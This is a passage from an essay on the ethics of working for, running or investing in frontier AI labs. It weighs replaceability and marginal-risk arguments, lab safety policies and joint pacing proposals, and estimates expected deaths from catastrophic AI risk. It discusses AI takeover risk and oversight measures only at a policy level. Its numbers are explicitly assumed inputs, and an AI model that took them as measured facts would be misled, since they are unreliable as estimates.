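If p is 0.5, r is 99.9 per cent, but if p is 0.05, r is only 40 per cent. So if all ten have doubts about the work, and each would take it only because somebody else would, she is replaceable largely because they reason as she does. Together they could leave the post empty. She can't change p by herself, but Glover notes that small acts sometimes start what he calls a spiral. For example, each person who abandons a currency makes the next person more likely to abandon it too. A principled resignation might work in the same way.

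For AI, though, the circle is probably incomplete, because many capable researchers think the work is good, or at least harmless, and need no excuse to apply. If even one equally good candidate wants the job, r is close to 1 whatever the doubters decide.

### The argument over lab jobs

People who argue about these jobs rarely think that being replaceable settles whether to take one. 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023, last substantially revised in August 2024) sums up its recommendation as "it's complicated". It recommends considering jobs in safety research, security and some kinds of policy, but advises readers to avoid most others, including sales and work on more powerful models, unless they trust the company enough to feel "awesome" about its being a force for good. It says that fast hiring and high salaries suggest the labs are short of talent, and that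 there is a strong common-sense case against doing harmful work yourself even if it would get done anyway.

80,000 Hours has become more cautious in its advice. In 2023, it thought that many jobs advancing AI capabilities, especially junior ones, would not be harmful, and it was unsure how such jobs fitted its general rule against harmful careers. 80000_Hours and Koehler (2024) wrote that events had since made them more concerned about working for companies that develop such capabilities. *Is it ever OK to take a harmful job* sets out the general rule, advising against any career that directly causes significant harm, even for the sake of a greater good, with exceptions for emergencies like Schindler's. As a rough guide, it suggests that the benefits might need to be 100 times larger than the harms, or anywhere from 10 to 1,000 times depending on one's moral views.

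80,000 Hours also quotes a different defence of capabilities work from one of its advisers, though it says it is wary of the argument. About 6,000 authors attended a leading AI conference in 2021, so one more researcher would have increased their number by only 1 in 6,000, while the experience could make that person much more useful to AI safety later. This argument relies on the contribution being small, so it would still work if nobody could replace the researcher. The adviser added that it doesn't hold for large labs or funders.

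Critics think even safety jobs do harm. Remmelt Ellen's *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* argues that visible safety teams help labs recruit idealistic researchers, lobby politicians and win customers, and that managers can move safety staff on to products. If so, a more capable safety researcher may do more harm than a less capable one. Ellen accepts this, and would "rather see less talented sketchy-looking people" join the labs.

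A commenter replied to Ellen that if safety-minded people turn these jobs down, the labs will hire people with less skill and less concern for safety, and will go on using them for publicity. The commenter thought even capabilities jobs probably do good on balance, because someone else would do the work about as well but without the same beliefs. This applies the formula consistently, since the work would be done either way and only the beliefs would differ. The argument then depends on how much one worried engineer can influence a lab, and on whether she stays worried. 80,000 Hours itself warns that colleagues and high pay can change people's minds for bad reasons.

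Ellen's better point is about the people who give the advice. 80,000 Hours lists lab jobs on its website, including some outside safety, and a staff member defended this in reply. Even if each applicant is easy to replace, a job board that sends hundreds of them can't assume the labs would find hundreds of others just as good. Its effect depends on how many people it persuades to apply and how many of them the labs would have found anyway.

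## May a lab count only the risk it adds to what its rivals create?

A company can make the same excuse as an engineer who says that someone else would do the job. It may admit that its models are dangerous but argue that its rivals would release equally dangerous ones if it closed. In AI policy, this is an argument about marginal risk, the risk a developer adds to what other developers already create. Absolute risk, by contrast, is the total risk that a lab's models pose, regardless of what others do.

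Suppose a lab's models, taken alone, have a 2 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, and its rivals' models together have a 10 per cent chance. The lab's absolute risk is 2 per cent, but its marginal risk depends on how the two dangers combine. If they are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is

1 − 0.98 × 0.90 = 11.8 per cent,

so the lab adds 1.8 percentage points. If the whole 2 per cent comes from terrorists who could get the same help from a rival's model, the lab adds nothing. And if the rivals depend on safety methods that the lab invents, so that their own risk would be 12 per cent without it, the lab lowers the total from 12 to 11.8 per cent. Its marginal risk is then negative.

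A lab's marginal risk is therefore the difference between the risk with the lab and the risk without it, and anyone who cares about expected harm should want to know it. It is hard to decide which of the rivals' risks to take as given. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) defines a marginal risk analysis as arguing that the risks from its own systems are relatively lower in view of those "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". The word "unavoidably" matters because a lab may be able to change what its rivals do.

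### How Anthropic changed its standard

Anthropic used to promise a limit on absolute risk. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) called the policy a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that would "keep risks below acceptable levels". Readers took this to mean the company would pause if it couldn't build the safeguards in time.

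Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, dropped that promise. Anthropic explained that it faced a collective action problem, since the overall danger depends on several developers and no single one can control it. It also admitted that its earlier plan had partly failed. Anthropic had hoped that when a model crossed a capability threshold, the evidence would persuade other companies and governments to act. Instead it found itself in a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that it was high either. Meanwhile the American government had shifted its focus to competitiveness and growth, and some of the safeguards Anthropic expected to need looked impossible for one company to build alone.

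The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The two differ most for models that can automate AI research. Anthropic plans ambitious security projects, complete logs of its important development work, systematic tests of its models' behaviour and a published report with outside review. It recommends that every developer go much further and make a strong argument that using or stealing its models won't make anyone, including a team backed by a leading state, significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic says it can't commit to following these recommendations on its own.

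It makes three further promises that depend on its competitors. The first two concern models that cross its threshold for automated research.

| What Anthropic would have to know | What it promises to do |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead |
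| Strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make that argument | Match or exceed their precautions as far as it can tell, and delay until it does |
| Strong evidence that a competitor uses a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily delay |

None of these covers the situation Anthropic fears most, in which competitors are close behind and some are careless. A single careless competitor releases Anthropic from the second promise, however careful the others are. Anthropic says it would also strongly consider pausing in other circumstances. The question is now practical, because Anthropic says it has met its threshold for automated research.

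Anthropic writes that its previous policy applied "without regard to" what other developers did, which isn't quite true. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, points out that the policy had always had an escape clause. The first version allowed looser restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling up so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. The second allowed weaker safeguards if another developer passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection. Until 2026, Anthropic started from strict safeguards that it could relax if rivals were lax, whereas it now starts from weaker ones that it will strengthen if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead. Williams and Freund add that Anthropic did not lower any protections already in place.

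The new policy does make the excuse harder to use quietly. If Anthropic thinks the industry's absolute risk is high and goes ahead partly because it adds little to that risk, it has to explain how it compares with its competitors, how that affected its decision, what good it expects to do by continuing, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role in the decision, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve. But the policy sets no level of absolute risk above which the company can no longer rely on the argument.

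### Rivals in other frameworks

OpenAI wrote a similar clause into its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. If another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. It must first confirm that the risks have really changed, say publicly that it is making an adjustment, and judge that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, which is a marginal test. It must also keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

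Google DeepMind was less strict in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, writing that its adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is closer to an absolute standard. Companies that sign it commit to going ahead with a model only if they find its systemic risks acceptable, although each company sets its own criteria.

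### The case for a careful lab staying in

Anthropic's main argument is that a pause by one careful developer could make the world less safe, because "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, has defended the change. He doesn't expect governments to hold the other labs back if Anthropic stops, and Williams and Freund quote him as saying that "sufficient regulation isn't looking likely".

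Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company's founding idea was to reduce the overall risk from AI below what it would be if Anthropic didn't exist. As an example, he says that when someone joins because of one of Anthropic's responsible practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few candidates have done so, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He concedes that the strategy works best for a leading company, and that being ahead also speeds up the field.

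This is a claim that the lab does good, because it means that the lab's marginal risk is negative and that the lab changes what its rivals do. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, offers only his own experience as evidence for the recruitment effect, but there is better evidence of Anthropic's influence. Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that adopted safety frameworks after Anthropic published the first one in 2023. Such frameworks later became a basis for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

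But a lab with this much influence can't also treat its rivals' behaviour as fixed. If its promises made other labs more cautious, weakening those promises may make the same labs less cautious. Williams and Freund worry that other companies will use version 3.0 as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, particularly on pausing. Any extra risk that results is part of Anthropic's marginal risk too.

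Carlsmith thinks that only the prospect of other people building superintelligence could justify trying to build it. A lab that agrees has to stop if its rivals do. Two such labs could each continue only because the other does. Real labs also face developers who would race regardless, but a lab should be able to say how much of its case depends on those developers and how much on developers who share its view.

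### The case against counting only the margin

Critics of marginal risk say that nobody accepts this defence in other dangerous fields. A virology lab with a 1 per cent chance each month of starting a pandemic can't excuse itself by pointing out that another lab is equally careless. This is surely right, but the marginal standard doesn't excuse the lab either. If the two labs' accidents are independent, the second lab raises the monthly chance of a pandemic from 1 to 1.99 per cent. Its marginal risk is therefore 0.99 percentage points, almost as high as its absolute risk of 1 per cent.

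Careless rivals make a lab's marginal risk low only if the harm would happen without the lab, as when a terrorist can switch to another model, or when any of several labs would build a system that kills everyone. A lab that uses the argument should therefore say which of its dangers meet this condition. It might have a good case about misuse that rival models already allow, but none about an accident inside its own building.

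The critics also object that a limit on marginal risk doesn't limit the total. A lab that may add no more than half a percentage point of risk per release can add five points in ten releases. The limit could apply to each month instead of each release, but other labs would have the same allowance. If ten labs each add a permitted one point a month, the risk rises by about ten points a month.

The problem gets worse if each lab measures its added risk against its rivals' models. Suppose three labs, A, B and C, take turns to release models, and each allows itself a model up to a tenth riskier than its rivals' riskiest model on the market. At the start, the riskiest model has a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. If each lab makes four releases a year and uses its full allowance, that chance rises over two years as follows.

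| Release | Lab | Risk of the riskiest model | Added by this release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 1.00% | – |
| 1 | A | 1.10% | 0.10 points |
| 2 | B | 1.21% | 0.11 points |
| 3 | C | 1.33% | 0.12 points |
| 12 | C | 3.14% | 0.29 points |
| 24 | C | 9.85% | 0.90 points |

The risk rises almost tenfold, although no single release adds as much as one percentage point. If the labs had all measured from the starting level of 1 per cent, the same rule would have capped the risk at 1.1 per cent.

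Each lab has also underestimated the risk it added. Lab A counted 0.10 points for its first release. If it had skipped that release and the others had kept to the rule and the timetable, every later release would have been one step lower, and the riskiest model after two years would have had a risk of 8.95 per cent instead of 9.85. The release therefore added 0.90 points by the end, nine times what A counted, because it also raised the risk that B and C allowed themselves.

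The real frameworks are stricter than the rule in this example. OpenAI's clause lets it relax its safeguards towards a careless rival's level but not below it, so if every lab followed the same clause, none would be the first to relax them. The baseline would rise only when a lab that didn't follow the clause raised it, and the others could then follow part of the way. Anthropic's policy commits it to acknowledge when its models pose significant absolute risks, even if their marginal contribution is small. That would show outsiders that the baseline was rising but wouldn't prevent it.

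### Is this a better excuse than the engineer's?

In one way, a lab has a stronger argument than an engineer that the work would continue without it. An engineer who turns down a job at a lab has to guess whether the next candidate would accept it and how good he would be. A lab can see that its rivals already have staff, chips and models, and are training new ones. If it closed, they would almost certainly carry on. A lab may also have more to lose by leaving, since it may give up its chance to study advanced models and some of its influence on governments.

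But a lab knows less about what its rivals would do if it merely slowed down. A delay gives them less reason to hurry, so the lab has far more influence over them than an engineer does. Each leading lab also creates a large part of the baseline risk against which the others measure what they add.

Williams and Freund think a pause by Anthropic, a leading lab, would also have credibly signaled that it took the risks seriously, and might have prompted others to address the collective action problem. They don't think that calling the risk unacceptable in a report, then justifying going ahead, would get the same reaction. Anthropic can fairly reply, from its experience with ambiguous evidence, that a pause it can't explain may look like a false alarm. Still, Williams and Freund note that if collective action is the problem, Anthropic should by its own logic push harder for regulation than it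 has.

A lab can also pause for a limited time instead of stopping or carrying on. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, reports that Anthropic put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. It also adopted a 14-day wait before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. At Anthropic's recent pace, six weeks of progress is roughly three points on its version of the Epoch index. The company evidently thought it could accept this delay without any promise from its rivals. A lab that says it can't pause because of competition should therefore say how long a pause it means.

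### Could the labs agree on limits?

In the autumn of 2026 the leading labs began discussing slowing down together, which tests whether "unavoidably" is accurate. Amodei had already called for governments and industry to govern the pace of AI, and for the United States to seek coordination with China. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reported that Anthropic, in a roadmap of 19 October, had promised a policy framework on the subject by mid-January.

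In November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested more specifically that developers agree on "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross them until people's ability to understand and monitor AI reaches some concrete milestone. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text after pretraining, so a lower score is better. Pachocki also published OpenAI's record of perplexity, which gave competitors a clearer view of the company's position, but he thought the need for shared safety measures outweighed this. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes Sam Altman's hope that the field will agree to common limits, and calls on Anthropic, Google and the rest to publish their own scores.

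On 30 November Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman repeated the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, where they call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that they want labs to put safeguards in place before each increase in capability. On the same day Amodei proposed legislation including speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement.

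Four days later Anthropic published its own curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) wrote that he was eager to collaborate on shared measures, but that perplexity had drawbacks as a limit. Perplexity leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches models to solve problems and write code, so it misses much of what makes them capable. A limit on perplexity would be easy to game and would push labs to do more reinforcement learning instead.

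Labs also measure their models' prediction error in different units. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens, or pieces of words, than OpenAI's do. Suppose two models have the same total error, 60, in predicting a passage. If one divides the passage into 60 tokens and the other into 80, their errors per token are 1 and 0.75. The second model looks better and would reach a common limit sooner, though it predicts the passage no better. Labs could avoid this by dividing the error by the number of characters, provided they also used the same passages.

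These disagreements are about how to measure a limit, and both companies say they want some form of joint pacing. Neither can now plausibly claim that it has no influence over the other's speed. But as of early December they had not agreed on a numerical limit, a way to verify it or a penalty for exceeding it, and an agreement between two companies would not bind anyone else. Amodei still thinks that stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build the technology first.

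Return to the lab that adds 1.8 points to a baseline of 10 per cent. Suppose that if every lab willing to accept a common limit did so, including this one, the total risk would fall from 11.8 to 4 per cent, all of it from developers who refuse. A serious proposal with a 1 in 10 chance of bringing that about is then worth

0.1 × (11.8 − 4) = 0.78 points,

or more than two-fifths of what the lab could achieve by closing. The gain would be smaller if those who refused became more dangerous once they took the lead, which is Anthropic's worry. A lab can protect itself by making its offer conditional, so that it slows down only while named competitors do the same and an outsider can check. If they refuse, it has lost little and has a much better claim that their risk is unavoidable. If it never makes the offer, it is in the position of the engineer who stays because her colleagues are staying and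 hasn't asked whether they would leave with her.

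## How much expected harm does this give for a lab, an engineer and an investor?

A contributor can estimate her expected harm by working out how much probability of catastrophe she adds, then multiplying by the lives at stake:

added probability = total risk × share of the work × (1 − replacement) × curve factor

expected deaths = added probability × lives at stake.

Total risk is the probability that AI development as a whole causes a catastrophe. Replacement is the fraction of her effect that others would supply if she dropped out. The curve factor is the risk added by the next unit of work, divided by the average risk per unit. It is 1 if risk rises in proportion to the work, and close to 0 if she is safely inside a buffer. Nobody has measured any of these, so every input below is an assumption. Surveys and company filings can only narrow the range of reasonable assumptions.

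### The engineer

Suppose total risk is 10 per cent, the catastrophe would kill all 8.2 billion people, and 10,000 researchers do equal shares of the work. With a curve factor of 1, the researchers together cause 820 million expected deaths, or 82,000 each. If others would supply 99 per cent of the engineer's effect without her, her share falls to 820 expected deaths, equivalent to a 1 in 10 million chance of killing everybody.

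These figures cover everything she does for the enterprise. If the enterprise takes ten years and she works on it for one, her expected harm is 82 deaths.

The 10 per cent comes from the middle of a very wide range of estimates. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reports how 1,321 AI researchers answered a survey question about extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. Their median was 5 per cent and their mean 16.2 per cent, and the middle 90 per cent of answers ran from 0 to 70 per cent. AI Impacts ran the survey in 2023, and its *FAQ* says that four wordings of the question got similar answers, though one had a median of 10 per cent. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists individual estimates from below 0.01 per cent (Yann LeCun) to 99.9 per cent (Roman Yampolskiy).

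Someone who trusts all the researchers equally should use the mean, because a few very high answers add a lot of expected harm and the median ignores how high they are. Kauk also asked 241 language models, whose answers clustered around 10 per cent, but those answers probably reflect what people had written. An engineer who already has a view should use her own figure, and if she agrees with LeCun, that figure will be so low that she hardly needs the inefficacy excuse.

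The 8.2 billion may be too high, because people could survive some of the outcomes the survey covers. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out that some people use "doom" to mean extinction, while others include disasters short of it. If outcomes that kill nobody make up half of the 10 per cent, the engineer's figure falls from 820 to 410. But the estimate also leaves out everyone who would never be born if humanity went extinct.

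The 10,000 is a round guess. Epoch AI warns that its staff counts for different labs aren't comparable, since it counts support staff at OpenAI but may miss their counterparts at Google. It also found that job openings at the labs have shifted towards people who help clients use AI, so total staff overstates the number of researchers. Labour and chips for experiments are equally important in the model Cotra used, so 1 per cent more researchers produce only about half a per cent more progress. That would halve the curve factor and reduce the 820 to 410.

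### Checking the engineer's figure by the clock

The earlier timing formula gives a second estimate. It multiplies the risk added per unit of time by the amount of time by which she brings dangerous systems forward. One researcher in 10,000 does in a year what the whole field does in a ten-thousandth of a year, or about 53 minutes. If a year's delay would lower the total risk by 1 percentage point, it would prevent 82 million expected deaths, and a 53-minute delay would prevent 8,200. If others would have done 99 per cent of her work anyway, her year's work adds 82 expected deaths.

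This estimate matches the first only because one percentage point a year for ten years adds up to the same 10 per cent. If a year's delay lowered the risk by a tenth of a point, it would be 8 deaths instead of 82. The check is still useful because the engineer may find it easier to judge what people would do with another year than to judge her share of the total risk.

A delay also postpones whatever good AI will do. About 60 million people die each year. If AI were going to prevent all of those deaths as soon as it arrived, which is an extreme assumption, a year's delay would lead to 60 million deaths. The delay would then do more good than harm only if it lowered the risk of extinction by more than about 0.7 percentage points.

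### The lab

Because there are so few labs, the average share can be badly misleading. In an example from an online debate about marginal risk, three developers are racing to build superintelligence. Each has an 80 per cent chance of building a system that could kill everyone, and a 10 per cent chance of having aligned it well enough by then. All three are equally likely to get there first, and the first system determines the outcome, because a well-aligned one would prevent dangerous ones later.

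The chance that at least one developer gets there is 1 − 0.2³, or 99.2 per cent. Nine times out of ten the first system is misaligned, so the chance of catastrophe is

0.992 × 0.9 = 89.28 per cent.

With only two developers, it is 0.96 × 0.9 = 86.4 per cent. The third developer adds 2.88 points, less than a tenth of the 29.76 points that would be its equal share of the total.

Now suppose instead that each lab has an independent 1 per cent chance of causing a fatal accident.

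| Labs | Total risk in the race | Added by the last lab | Total risk from accidents | Added by the last lab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72% | 72 points | 1% | 1 point |
| 2 | 86.4% | 14.4 points | 1.99% | 0.99 points |
| 3 | 89.28% | 2.88 points | 2.97% | 0.98 points |

The third lab adds only a twenty-fifth as much risk as the first in the race case, but almost as much as the first in the accident case. If the labs' risks are independent, each must be high for overdetermination to substantially reduce the risk that one lab adds. So a lab that uses overdetermination as an excuse has to believe that the situation is already desperate. A lab may also add little risk if the labs' risks are linked. For example, if all the labs use the same methods and there is a 1 per cent chance that those methods are fatally flawed, a third lab may add almost nothing.

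But if the catastrophe kills everyone, adding 2.88 percentage points to the risk still means 236 million expected deaths, compared with about 80 million for the third lab in the accident case. Each of the three racing labs adds only 2.88 points to the risk the other two would create. These three additions sum to 8.64 points, although the labs together create a risk of 89.28 per cent.

A lab could also lower the risk by joining the race. Suppose the third lab has a 20 per cent chance of aligning its system, twice that of its rivals. Each lab is equally likely to be first, so the average chance of success is (10 + 10 + 20)/3, or 13.3 per cent, and the chance of catastrophe is 0.992 × 0.867, or about 86.0 per cent. That is 0.4 percentage points lower than if the lab had stayed out, which saves an expected 35 million lives. Joining lowers the risk only if the lab's chance of success is above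 about 19 per cent.

But if the third lab's entry hurries the others so much that each one's chance of success falls from 10 to 5 per cent, the total goes back to 89.28 per cent. The lab then does as much harm as if it had been no more careful than its rivals. In the accident case, care can only reduce the risk that a lab adds, since a lab that stays out can't have an accident. So a lab that claims to make the world safer by taking part needs to show that it might prevent another lab's catastrophe and that it doesn't make its rivals more reckless.

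### The investor

If a firm worth $1 trillion is responsible for a fifth of the total risk, it accounts for 164 million expected deaths. An investor with $10,000 in the firm owns one part in 100 million of it, so his average share is about 1.6 expected deaths.

Real valuations give similar figures. Oreskovic (*Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*, 2026) reported that Anthropic's first public share sale valued the company at $1.5 trillion, which would make the investor's share of the expected harm 1.1 deaths. By the end of the first day's trading, the company was worth about $1.75 trillion, according to The Straits Times (*Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, 2026). That would lower his share to 0.9 deaths, although the lab's work hadn't changed during the day. Part of a company's market value is a guess about future profits, so the fraction an investor owns is a poor measure of how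 much of the work he pays for.

Spending is a better measure. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic to debut on Wall Street with a $1.5 trillion valuation*, reported that leases and other contracts commit Anthropic to $900 billion of future spending on computing and infrastructure. If that spending produces a fifth of the total risk, each $10,000 of it accounts for about 1.8 expected deaths.

The estimate also depends on how much the money changes what the firm does. Ortutay reports that Anthropic itself sold about 956 million of the 980 million shares in the offering, so nearly all the money went to the company. Existing holders sold the rest, and Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) confirms that the company receives nothing from those sales. But Anthropic already had $131 billion in cash before the offering, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), so another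 $10,000 may have changed nothing immediately. Its commitments are several times larger than its cash, though, so it will probably need the money eventually.

If others would have supplied nine-tenths of the money an investor put into new shares, his 1.6 expected deaths become 0.16. For a buyer of existing shares, the figure is 0.0016 if the market cancels out 99.9 per cent of his effect. He can't offset this harm by outvoting management, at least at Anthropic, where a single share held by the founders' company carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on most matters.

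### What shrinks, and what doesn't

If AI's benefits and harms depend on the same work, a contributor's share of both shrinks by the same factors. Suppose the benefits are worth 500 million lives and the expected deaths are 820 million. The engineer's average share is then 50,000 lives saved and 82,000 lost. With 99 per cent replacement, her share falls to 500 saved and 820 lost, a net loss of 320 lives.

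Her salary doesn't shrink in this way, because she would lose all of it if she left, even if somebody else did 99 per cent of her work. The easier she is to replace, the more her case for staying depends on what she personally gets from the job. At 99.9999 per cent replacement, the net harm is only 0.03 deaths, and a good salary might plausibly outweigh it. She could also donate $100,000 a year for ten years to a charity that saves a life for every $5,000. That would save 200 people, which is still fewer than 320.

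We can do the same for the investor, leaving aside benefits to the world. Suppose he eventually makes $5,000 on his $10,000. He makes about $30,000 for each expected death if he bought new shares, and about $3 million if he bought existing ones. American regulators commonly value preventing one death at more than $10 million. His profit per expected death would reach that level only if other investors replaced about 99.97 per cent of his effect. That could well be true of existing shares, but is much less likely for new ones.

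### Which inputs matter most?

The table starts from the engineer's 820 expected deaths and changes one input at a time. The 64 per cent replacement figure comes from the earlier example in which labs fill most of their vacancies from each other. The other alternative values are illustrations or come from the survey evidence.

| Input | Starting value | Lower estimate | Higher estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
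| Total risk | 10% | 0.01%: 0.8 deaths | 70%: 5,740 deaths |
| Number of researchers | 10,000 | 50,000: 164 deaths | 5,000: 1,640 deaths |
| Replacement | 99% | 99.99%: 8 deaths | 64%: 29,500 deaths |
| Curve factor | 1 | 0.01: 8 deaths | 3: 2,460 deaths |
| People killed | 8.2 billion | 4.1 billion: 410 deaths | – |

Total risk has the widest range, but an engineer who already thinks catastrophe is a real possibility can rule out most of it. For her, replacement usually matters most. Raising the replacement figure from 99 to 99.99 per cent cuts the expected harm from her work a hundredfold, and she couldn't learn from any lab's hiring records which figure is right.

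None of these changes can turn harm into benefit. That depends on the sign of her effect, which she may not know either. Suppose she thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that her work adds 820 expected deaths and a 40 per cent chance that it prevents as many. Her expected harm is then

0.6 × 820 − 0.4 × 820 = 164 deaths.

At 50 per cent it is zero, and below that she should expect to save lives.

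Safety researchers have the best claim to reduce expected harm overall, and the benefit of their work is divided among few people. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, suggested that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight. If 300 people do all the safety work and it lowers the total risk by 2 percentage points, each saves an average of about 547,000 expected lives, before adjusting for the chance that someone else would have done the same work. That is more than six times the average researcher's expected harm. Someone who agrees with Ellen that safety teams mainly help the labs recruit and lobby will doubt that they lower the risk by 2 points, or will think they raise it. And because so few people work on safety, most other employees can't assume their own work makes AI safer.

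### The same sum for the climate

Philosophers and scientists have made similar estimates for greenhouse gases. John Nolt estimated in 2011 that an average American's lifetime emissions cause the suffering or death of one or two people. As Kawall (2011) explains in *Future Harms and Current Offspring*, Nolt reasoned that the average American emits roughly one two-billionth of the gases responsible for climate change, which may seriously harm or kill two billion people over the next thousand years.

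In *A "Famine, Affluence, and Morality" for Climate Change?*, Avram Hiller used Nolt's figure to calculate that a 25-mile Sunday drive does about six hours of serious harm to one person or, as he puts it, ruins someone's afternoon. He treats average harm as a reasonable estimate of the harm that one more drive adds, but accepts that this estimate would be far too high if catastrophe were certain whatever anyone did. The three racing labs are close to that situation.

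Later estimates rely on more data. Bressler (2021), in *The mortality cost of carbon*, added deaths from changing temperatures to an economic model of the climate and found that 4,434 tonnes of carbon dioxide, the lifetime emissions of 3.5 Americans, cause one expected death, or 0.29 deaths per American. The world average is 0.08 per person, according to Columbia University's climate news site, State of the Planet. Broome (2024), in *Writings on Climate Change to 4 November 2024*, estimates that an average American's emissions shorten other people's lives by about half a year in total if the world responds fairly strongly to climate change, and by six or seven years if it barely responds.

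Parncutt (2019), in *The Human Cost of Anthropogenic Global Warming*, estimates, only to an order of magnitude, that burning a trillion tonnes of carbon will cause about a billion premature deaths, with a likely range from 300 million to 3 billion. That is one death per thousand tonnes of carbon, or about 3,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide, which is close to Bressler's figure. But the two estimates cover different deaths, since Parncutt includes those from hunger, disease and violence over a century or two.

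On these figures, the engineer's 820 expected deaths are nearly 3,000 times the number that Bressler's estimate gives for one American's lifetime emissions, and the investor's 0.16 is about half that number. The climate figures have a much firmer basis than the AI figures. A tonne of carbon dioxide has nearly the same effect whoever emits it, and Broome argues that total harm is roughly proportional to total emissions. AI research has no such unit, and there is no past catastrophe from which to estimate the damage.

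Kawall objects that Nolt's method confuses a small part of many deaths with one whole death. Giving one person a lethal dose of poison kills him, but dividing the dose among two billion people probably hurts nobody. The objection is fair against some ways of sharing out harm, but it doesn't affect the engineer's estimate. Before adjusting for replacement, she gives each of 8.2 billion people an extra 1 in 100,000 chance of dying, not a harmless dose, and that amounts to 82,000 expected deaths.

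Kawall also points out that an American who tried to stop emitting altogether might lose her job and her health care, and so only shift the suffering to herself. The engineer can stop contributing more easily, because she can change jobs and go on living much as before.

### Are the numbers too uncertain to use?

Axios states that there is no scientific way to determine the odds of AI killing off humanity. The expected-harm estimate multiplies those odds by four more guesses, so it may be wrong by a factor of a thousand. Someone could fairly object that an engineer who wants to keep her job and a critic who thinks she should leave will each find inputs that support their own view.

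But not knowing how large a harm is doesn't make its expected size small. Suppose the engineer thinks her true figure is equally likely to be 0.08, 8 or 820 deaths. Her expected harm is the average, 276 deaths, almost all of which comes from the highest figure. As with a supposed buffer, she could get the average below one death only if she were almost certain that the highest figure was wrong. Hiller compares climate sceptics to someone holding a grenade that might not be live, who still shouldn't throw it at a group of people.

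Uncertainty about whether a contribution does more harm than good is a better objection, because harms and benefits can cancel. Even Bressler's range for 4,434 tonnes of carbon dioxide includes a benefit, running from about three deaths caused to three-quarters of a death prevented. His central estimate is still one death caused, so a reader who accepts the range has a reason to emit less. The engineer is in the same position if she thinks her work is more likely to add risk than to remove it, and the possible harm is about as large as the possible benefit. If she can't tell which is more likely, the calculation gives her no reason either to leave or to stay.

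The numbers are more useful for comparing jobs than for deciding whether any one of them is acceptable, because total risk and the number of lives at stake are the same for each job and cancel out. Suppose one job would give an engineer twice as much influence as another over how fast capabilities grow. If she turned it down, the labs would replace 90 per cent of her effect in the first job, but 99 per cent in the second. The first job then does 2 × 0.10/0.01 = 20 times as much expected harm, whether the chance of catastrophe is 1 per cent or 50. She still has to guess how easily the labs could replace her, but she can at least ask the people hiring.

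## May a very small chance be ignored?

On the estimate above, all of an engineer's work for the enterprise together has about a 1 in 10 million chance of killing everybody. She might accept the arithmetic but say that a chance that small doesn't count, however many lives depend on it.

Some philosophers think we should ignore tiny chances whatever is at stake. Their usual example is Pascal's Mugging, in which a stranger asks you for a little money and promises to use magic to give you a thousand quadrillion happy days in the Seventh Dimension. He is almost certainly lying. But if you allow any chance that he can keep any promise, however large, he can raise the offer until paying him has the higher expected value. As *Tiny probabilities of great value* explains, philosophers use "fanaticism" for the view that even the tiniest chance of a good enough outcome is better than the certainty of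 a lesser one. To avoid fanaticism, Bradley Monton proposes in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* that we treat very small probabilities as zero. Nicholas Smith has defended a similar rule.

### Unlikely outcomes and unlikely differences

Some versions of this rule don't help the engineer, because they ignore only unlikely outcomes. Pruss (2022), for example, would leave the best and worst outcomes out of a calculation if they are improbable enough. But the engineer thinks catastrophe has a 10 per cent chance, which is too high for any sensible cut-off to exclude. The calculation therefore gives full weight to an increase in that probability from 10 to 10.00001 per cent.

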